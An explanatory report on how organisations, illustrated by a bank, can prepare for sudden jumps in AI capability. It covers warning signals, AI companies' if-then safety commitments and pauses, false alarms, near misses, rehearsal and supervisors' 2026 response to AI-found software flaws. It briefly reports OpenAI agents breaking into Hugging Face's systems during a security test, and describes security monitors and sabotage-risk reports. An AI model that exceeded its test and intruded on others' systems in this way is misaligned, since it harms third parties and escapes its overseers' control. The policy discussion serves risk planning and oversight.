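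The officer's team will disagree about what an alarm means because its members disagree about how common jumps are. An alarm raises the chance of a jump that quarter to only about 2 percent for the half that puts the chance at 1 percent a year, but to about 32 percent for the half that uses a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. They would still disagree about the night staff. But both halves should accept a $100,000 restoration exercise that could prevent the same $10 million loss, because it costs 1 percent of the loss and both estimates are higher than that.

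This alarm would come more than a year too late to help with the login systems, because that work has an eighteen-month lead time. The trigger for it has to be an earlier signal, which will probably be less reliable.

### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This effect, called critical slowing down, provides a statistical warning even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

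The bank's payments desk could show this effect. If half of any unusual backlog remains after each day, about 6 percent is left after four days. If the bank cuts staff until 90 percent remains after each day, about 66 percent is left after four days, so new backlogs pile up on old ones.

The officer doesn't have to wait for a large backlog to notice the change, because it also affects the ordinary ups and downs. Suppose a fraction a of each disturbance remains a day later, and new disturbances of the same typical size keep arriving. The correlation between one day's backlog and the next is then a, and the variance, which measures the size of the swings, is proportional to:

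1/(1 − a²)

The variance becomes about four times as large when *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. Marten Scheffer and colleagues described these and other signs in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009).

The warning signs have appeared in experiments with yeast and whole lakes. In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added fertiliser to a lake and stopped when the indicators passed limits set in advance. Algae soon fell to about the level in an unfertilised lake nearby, while a third lake that kept receiving fertiliser had a large bloom. This is good evidence that a statistical trigger can work, but the researchers knew what was pushing the lake towards its threshold, measured it frequently and could stop the cause at once.

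Past collapses are weaker evidence for warning signals. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that a system can collapse by chance alone, and that its variance and correlation may rise beforehand just as they would near a threshold. Studying only the systems that collapsed will therefore turn up too many apparent warnings.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether these signs can predict a date. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so in *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 instead. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095.

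Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data*. When they tried other plausible temperature records and ways of filling the gaps in them, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Niklas Boers, a co-author of the reply, had reported in 2021 that the circulation showed signs of losing stability. The reply leaves that possibility open but removes most of the reason to trust a particular date.

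A technology may show no such signal before a jump. Critical slowing down requires a system that returns to a stable state after each disturbance, but AI capabilities keep growing and have no stable state. A jump can also come from a discovery, as with the ceramic superconductor of 1987, so there may be no gradual loss of stability to detect. The data are sparse too, with only eleven new records in Epoch's index in eighteen months. The officer could more usefully apply the method to her own payments desk, where she has daily figures and can stop cutting staff if backlogs start taking longer to clear.

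### If-then commitments

AI companies have set triggers for themselves through if-then commitments, which are public promises to take stated measures if a stated capability appears. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies for their laws.

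Each policy sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for the capability and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. Because safeguards take time to build, the company needs a safety margin in its tests so that it can detect when a model is approaching the threshold.

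The margin has to cover progress between tests as well as during the lead time. If a company tests every six months and needs another three months to finish its safeguards, its margin should equal nine months' progress. In mid-2024, a company that relied on the 6-point yearly trend in Epoch's index would have set a margin of 4.5 points, but the best score rose by almost 13 points over the next six months.

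Anthropic's first policy called for a warning while models still had only a sixth of the dangerous level of "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but a margin is most important when capabilities jump suddenly.

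### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has a High and a Critical threshold for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

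OpenAI has acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, described this as a precaution and not a firm finding. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

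"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a reversible pause. Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance that the model had reached the Critical level could justify a few weeks' delay if the safeguards prevented a large enough loss. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept training and testing a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks, until it confirmed the level on 1 September.

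The precautions delayed training and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work required.

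OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, and that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release and launched Astra two days after the designation, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. A false alarm disrupts some customers much more than others, because a user in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, while a task running through another company's software stops.

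Here a published threshold affected a company's actions, but it explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI links the two-week training pause to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. An organisation that watched only for new capabilities would have had no trigger to respond to that incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, less than a month after its first warning.

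Since then, OpenAI has relied less on thresholds alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before its release. A model can't move to the next stage until someone approves it, even if it hasn't crossed a threshold. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

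### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

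Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. To recognize either situation, the company must know a good deal about its rivals. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

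The original promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to reach a threshold. They already considered a pause unlikely. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

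Williams and Freund also describe how the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models this strong whether or not they crossed the threshold.

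The new policy then removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The timing doesn't prove that the incentive affected either decision, but outsiders could hardly check a judgement that the company called subjective.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on those goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. This is useful evidence of effort, but a company can meet all its goals and still release a model that its old policy would have held back.

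Anthropic paused anyway nine months after dropping the promise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. It called the delay proactive rather than a response to any particular danger. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI system to research future models. A fixed wait leaves less to argue about than a capability threshold, because nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous before the wait begins.

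### Tests as triggers

A trigger depends on a measurement, which can become unreliable just when the bank needs it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow AI progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so METR's current test could not reliably show when AI had reached that point.

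OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could no longer measure progress. OpenAI built a version of the test from newer flaws and also had experts test the model on a hardened browser and operating system. In the expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Expert tests are slower and harder to repeat than a benchmark, but these were much closer to what the threshold describes.

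Anthropic tried to solve the problem by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. According to its record of changes, since October 2024 it has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. A saturated test then counts against the developer because it can no longer be used to show that the model is safe. The drawback is subjectivity, which the company complained about in February 2026.

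Outside assessors could make judgements about whether a threshold has been reached more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. A developer may put off declaring that a threshold has been reached if the required response is expensive. Embedded assessment addresses this worry if the assessors can publish their findings and don't depend on the company for their income.

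The officer can decide in advance what to do if the signpost stops working. For example, if the best models complete all 32 steps of the attack, or the institute stops publishing results, the bank could carry out its cheap measures immediately and choose a new signpost within a month.

Differences between rivals are harder to deal with, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans. Each plan would state a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Such commitments could reassure developers that others would slow down too, but only if an authority could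 check whether a trigger had occurred.

The bank has less of this problem, because practising how to restore its systems protects it whatever its competitors do. But suspending online payments could drive customers to banks that stayed open, and the officer should include that loss in C.

### Automatic tripwires or judgement

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, but advise against tripwires that would set off a response automatically. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated tests designed to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. This is weak evidence against tripwires, since governments had mostly not committed in advance to act on those milestones. It supports the narrower conclusion that a milestone alone won't make anyone act.

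Their stronger argument is that people who choose a threshold years ahead may misjudge how dangerous crossing it will be, and the right response will depend on circumstances they can't foresee. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally set, would not require those safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that prompts further tests. An automatic rule would have required the full safeguards for what the company now considered a lesser danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was at least the ninth version of the policy in less than three years.

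Advocates of committing in advance reply that discretion fails under pressure. Mengesha argues that managers resist written triggers because they want to stay free to decide, and that without shared plans, people will have the most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write emergency plans for specific AI threats, possibly with "red-lines" or "triggers" that activate them, and hold regular drills.

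Their case relies mostly on evidence from other fields. Mengesha cites international health rules that require countries to report certain signals within a fixed time. These rules support agreeing in advance on who must tell whom, and how quickly. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. This supports making thresholds clear, but it also suggests that commitments may fail in AI, where nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

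The AI companies' record gives each side some support. Anthropic gave up its promise because of competition, as advocates of binding rules would expect. But the promise was also a commitment made in advance, and it failed because Anthropic could rewrite it. Companies paused by choice in November 2026, though only after the Hugging Face incident had raised public concern about the pace of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but even he does not want restraint to depend only on each company's judgement. He asks for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

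An automatic response makes most sense when it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. OpenAI uses one in its own research. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. People still judge whether the alarm is real, but the work stops if they are unsure or slow. The company can restart the work later, so a false alarm causes some delay.

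The officer could use the same principle to set the bank's triggers. The last column of the table gives each measure's cost-loss ratio, but she still has to judge whether a jump is at least that likely once the trigger occurs.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides | Chance of a jump needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best downloadable model averages 16 of the 32 steps | Hold an extra restoration exercise | Starts automatically | 1% |
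| The average reaches 24 steps | Add night staff and check unusual payments by hand for a quarter | Starts automatically, but the officer can cancel it | 5% |
| A downloadable model completes the attack and another bank reports a similar intrusion | Suspend instant online payments | The directors, within a day | 50% |

Each entry should also have an end date. Without one, the night staff might stay on for years because nobody wants to be responsible for sending them home. The bank could end the extra shifts after one quarter unless the officer renews them, and she should have to give a current reason.

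## How does an organisation stay ready for years?

The bank may go years without reaching any of its triggers. Meanwhile, staff will experience false alarms and near misses, and both can make them less ready. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where most warnings of the rarest hazards are false.

### False alarms and trust

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust after repeated false alarms, which leads people to ignore a real warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested it in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* by asking participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*).

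A computer advised participants over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. For some participants it recommended salt whenever the chance of frost reached 10 percent, and for others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent. The table shows the results for each threshold, with trust rated from 1 to 6.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of following the advice | Average trust |
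|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.8 |

Trust fell as false alarms increased, but by less than half a point. LeClerc measured compliance by how much more often participants made the recommended choice than people who got no advice. The difference was 5 percent at the lowest threshold, 16 or 17 percent at the middle two, and zero at the highest, where participants' trust ratings were highest and the advice would have cost them the most.

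Half of the advised participants also saw the chance of frost. At the 20 percent threshold, seeing it increased the effect of the advice on compliance from 11 to 20 percent and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8, just short of statistical significance. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without stating the chance made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

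The participants were students with an average age of 19, playing for small prizes. The share of false alarms varied only from 53 to 68 percent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 95 percent of alarms are false.

Stating a probability can also backfire. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of frost was between about 17 and 23 percent, people who saw it salted less often than people who saw only the forecast temperature, even though salting was worth the money. A jump will usually be less likely than that even after an alarm, and people may take the officer's low number as a reason to do nothing. LeClerc cites medical research in which people took more precautions, sometimes too many, when they learned how far a risk had risen above its usual level. The officer could give the probability, how far it has risen, and the reason for acting. In the earlier example, she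 would say that the chance of a jump this quarter is 16 percent, eight times the usual figure, and that extra night staff are worth paying for at anything above 5 percent.

Field studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting evidence on the cry-wolf effect. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. Their results imply that when a county's share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. They also cite work by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who linked high false-alarm ratios to a 29 to 40 percent increase in casualties.

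However, almost two-thirds of the people surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10, even though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Either false alarms affect people without their realising it, or something else about those counties explains the difference. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, partly because few of the people they contacted agreed to take part.

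Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people acted. This is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than the size of the survey suggests. The average ratio was about 87 percent, and some 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, so the survey had few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

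Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* describes how its office in Birmingham, Alabama, cut false alarms after a disastrous series of tornadoes. Lim and colleagues report that false alarms have become less common nationally since 2012, but that forecasters have also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice. The officer should therefore try explaining her alarms better before she tries to reduce their number.

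### Near misses that feel like success

A near miss is an event in which only chance prevented a failure. Suppose an intruder gets into the bank's payments system, and a routine restart happens to disconnect him before he can move any money. The incident report will show no loss, so the directors may conclude that the defences work, even though only the timing of the restart stopped the theft.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but lower after a failure. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

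Those people felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This bias therefore differs from reasonable updating, where several quiet years can justify a lower estimate. A narrow escape also shows that the bank's defences can fail, which a quiet year does not.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about a household and a planned cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, warns that the first, reassuring interpretation is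 much more common.

Managers can influence which interpretation prevails. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. This pattern comes from one agency's records, and something else that changed at the same time could explain it. Still, the officer could easily add a line to every incident report estimating what the loss would have been without the lucky event.

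### Preparing without committing to act

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March, David Sencer, the director of the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and within two weeks President Gerald Ford announced a programme to do so.

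Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) and reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. The virus did not spread beyond the base, and the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Vaccination began on 1 October anyway. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that most patients recover from but that kills some. Later analysis put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 cases.

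Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised officials for deciding more in March than they needed to. Making the vaccine took months, so officials had to order it early, but they could have waited for signs of spread before giving it to anyone. They had also never agreed on what evidence would make them reconsider, so a quiet summer did not lead to a new decision.

Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme in a 2006 article, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They had a reasonable case against leaving the vaccine in a warehouse. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, and protection takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination. At the pace of 1976, vaccinating everyone in the United States would have taken about a year, although people would surely have come in faster during a real pandemic.

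Separating preparation from activation therefore works only if activation is quick. The American government separated them more successfully in 2020, when it paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before trials had finished, but gave no doses outside the trials until regulators had authorised them. Two vaccination programmes aren't much evidence, but the reasoning is strong, because an early order saves time without committing anyone to the risks of using the product.

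At the bank, the $3 million design for the new login system is preparation and the full purchase is activation. The directors should approve them separately and write down what would lead them to cancel the purchase. They should also remember that activation would still take a year.

### Alerts with an end date

Japan has to warn people about a danger that is slightly more likely than usual but still very unlikely. The Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off Japan's Pacific coast, produces great earthquakes every century or two. On 8 August 2024 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near the trough's western end, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a much larger one might follow.

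The agency relied on the worldwide record, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had led to one of magnitude 8 or more nearby within a week. That is about 0.4 percent, compared with a chance of roughly 0.1 percent in an ordinary week at the Nankai Trough. The government told people to carry on with normal life, but to check their supplies and escape routes and be ready to leave quickly. It reserved advance evacuation of some coastal areas for a higher level of alert. After a week without a great earthquake, it ended the special call for caution but said the danger had not disappeared.

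People interpreted "normal life" in different ways. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Trains slowed on part of the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the season, while other resorts kept theirs open. The government later revised its guidance to give businesses and local authorities a clearer idea of what to keep running.

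Japan issued a similar advisory for its northern Pacific coast in December 2025, after an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Aomori. Officials put the chance of a much larger earthquake within a week at around 1 percent and again asked people to continue their daily lives. None occurred that week either.

Critics of the system, including the seismologist Robert Geller, doubt that anyone can forecast these earthquakes well enough to justify such warnings. The official long-term odds are disputed. A government panel had put the chance of a great Nankai earthquake within thirty years at 80 percent, but in September 2025 it replaced that figure with two ranges, 60 to more than 90 percent under one model and 20 to 50 percent under another. The advisory depends less on those models because it uses the worldwide record of what follows a large earthquake, but six cases are a small sample.

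Even if the 0.4 percent is right, there is a 92 percent chance that the first twenty advisories will all pass without a great earthquake. If officials called for evacuation each time, they would probably lose the public's cooperation long before a great earthquake followed an advisory. Stating the low probability in advance makes it harder to call an advisory a mistake when a quiet week follows. LeClerc's results give some reason to expect that this helps, though a handful of advisories can't show whether it will.

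There is also little evidence that the end date itself helps, because Japan has not tried an open-ended advisory for comparison. The main argument for an end date is that people can keep a bag by the door for a week but not for a year. The risk of a larger earthquake also falls quickly after the first, so a one-week advisory covers much of the extra danger.

A freely downloadable AI model doesn't become less dangerous just because a week or a quarter has passed. When the bank's extra night shifts are due to end, the officer therefore has to decide whether the danger has passed, for example because suppliers have fixed the flaws the model exploits, or whether the bank needs to change its staffing permanently.

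### The rule that no war was coming

Britain made the opposite mistake between the world wars. In August 1919 the War Cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. This became known as the Ten-Year Rule. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the government to let the ten years restart automatically each day unless someone successfully challenged the assumption.

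The original assumption was correct, as no great war broke out before 1929. The rule itself held each day until September 1929, exactly ten years before Britain declared war on Germany, and nothing visible happened on the day it became false. In March 1932, seven and a half years before the war, the government abandoned the rule after Japan had invaded Manchuria, but it warned the forces not to expect much more money during the economic crisis.

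Annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later and £102 million in 1932. Historians dispute how much of this fall the Ten Year Rule caused. Most of it came immediately after the First World War, when any government would have cut spending. Prices also fell during the 1920s, so the later cuts were smaller than they look. John Ferris argued in a 1987 article, *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919–1924*, that the rule did little to constrain the forces in its early years. Churchill later maintained that the rule had been a reasonable judgement when he left office in 1929.

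The rule did more damage after 1928, because it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to prepare. It also made funding hardest to get for long projects, which needed to start earliest. Arms makers lost orders, and as a result lost skilled workers and equipment that could not be replaced quickly, even with new money. In 1934 officials proposed a programme to repair the worst deficiencies in Britain's defences, which they expected to take five years.

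The bank could adopt such a rule without noticing. Suppose it spends $2 million a year on readiness and cuts that by a fifth after every quiet year. Each cut looks modest, but after five years only about $660,000 remains, less than the $1 million that restoration practice alone costs. The directors could prevent this by setting aside 1 percent of the bank's $200 million annual profit each year and reviewing the percentage every three years. They could lower it if they had good evidence that the danger had fallen, but they would have to state that evidence and compare their assumption with the bank's longest lead time.

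The Ten-Year Rule is good evidence that people can keep an assumption after the reasons for it have gone, but weaker evidence for reserving a fixed share of the budget. A protected budget can still be used to fund obsolete defences, and Britain might have spent more on the wrong weapons if it had had one. Directors can set aside meeting time in the same way. Fifteen minutes each quarter would be enough to review near misses and signposts, even when nothing has changed.

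### Rehearsal

People lose skills they don't use, even if the funding continues. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of many earlier experiments. It found that people lost much of what they had learned after more than a year without practice, and that their skill at mental tasks faded faster than their skill at physical ones. This is the strongest evidence for any of the practices here, though most of it comes from individuals rather than whole organisations.

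One financial firm kept rehearsing for years without an emergency. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, Rick Rescorla, the head of security at what became Morgan Stanley, made staff practise walking down the stairs every few months, although some senior bankers objected. On 11 September 2001 the firm had about 2,700 people in the South Tower, and all but thirteen survived. The drills were only part of the reason. The other tower was hit sixteen minutes earlier, which gave people time to leave, and most of the firm's offices were below the floors where the second plane struck. Most people below those floors escaped whether or not they had practised.

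In Trainor and colleagues' survey on tornado warnings, people with a family emergency plan also had more than twice the odds of taking protective action, compared with people without one. This does not prove that the plan made the difference, because cautious families may be more likely both to write a plan and to follow a warning.

Rehearsing one scenario can also prepare people for the wrong event, as Britain's influenza exercises did before Covid-19. The bank should therefore vary the exercise, for example by repeating it without the person who normally leads the response. The officer should also have the payments desk make some real payments by hand, because a discussion won't show whether staff still know how.

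### When success looks like waste

If preparation works, it can be hard to tell whether it was needed. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the affected software. The US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates often started at $300 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

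In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. Countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and South Korea, had no more trouble than those that had spent heavily.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem, replied in a 2017 lecture that the repairs had removed faults that would have caused serious failures. Countries that started late also had advantages that Quiggin's comparison may not show. They often relied less on old computer systems and could use software that international suppliers had already repaired. Some remaining faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

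Both sides can be partly right. A bank that repaired the program calculating its customers' interest probably spent its money well, while one that hired consultants to certify its office printers probably did not. The total bill doesn't show how much went to each kind of work. Staff making the repairs also had an advantage that people preparing for an AI jump lack, because they knew the date and could work towards it and then stop.

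Organisations that prevent a disaster get little credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A chief risk officer may also have little incentive to prepare if her directors remember the crises she handled well but not the ones she prevented.

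It can be just as unfair to condemn a decision because it turned out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision, based on the same information, as worse when it has a bad outcome. Dillon and Tinsley found the same tendency in NASA managers' ratings. A 2 to 20 percent chance of a pandemic justified ordering the swine flu vaccine, even though no pandemic came. Officials can still be criticised for not reconsidering the programme, which they had good reason to do by September.

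The officer can make a fairer review possible by writing a one-page record of each major decision on the day the bank makes it. The record would give her team's range of probabilities, the expected cost, the options the team rejected and the evidence that would change its mind. Experiments on outcome bias are strong evidence that people need some protection from hindsight, but weaker evidence that a written record provides it, because reviewers who know the result may read the record unfairly too. She could reduce that problem by asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to judge the decision from the page alone.

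## What did banks and their supervisors do when a jump came in 2026?

European banks had spent years rehearsing for cyberattacks when AI suddenly became much better at finding software flaws. In early April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, the model missing from Epoch's index, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every big operating system and web browser. Supervisors had already told banks to plan for attacks that succeed, although they had not predicted the month in which the jump would come.

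### From the disclosure to the deadline

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It first gave about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, the chance to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of several leading Wall Street banks to a meeting that also included Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions.

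Many of the Europeans were discussing a model they had not been able to test. One bank executive thought the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but said it was "too early to know". Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked when regulators should write the rules, since acting too early might miss the target or distort the technology's development, while waiting too long might let things get out of control.

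The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises just over a hundred of the euro area's largest banks, first met them in late May to discuss what they should do. In a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, Frank Elderson (2026), asked for urgency without alarm. He considered tools like Mythos a structural change because they exploit flaws much faster than earlier tools and can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. They can also work out which flaw a patch (a software repair) fixes and attack systems that don't have the patch yet.

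That last ability makes slow repairs more dangerous. Suppose the officer's bank takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to turn it into an attack. The bank's systems are exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. But rushing repairs is risky too. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries, including finance.

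The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), published on 7 July, the new AI models will probably strengthen defences eventually but give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term.

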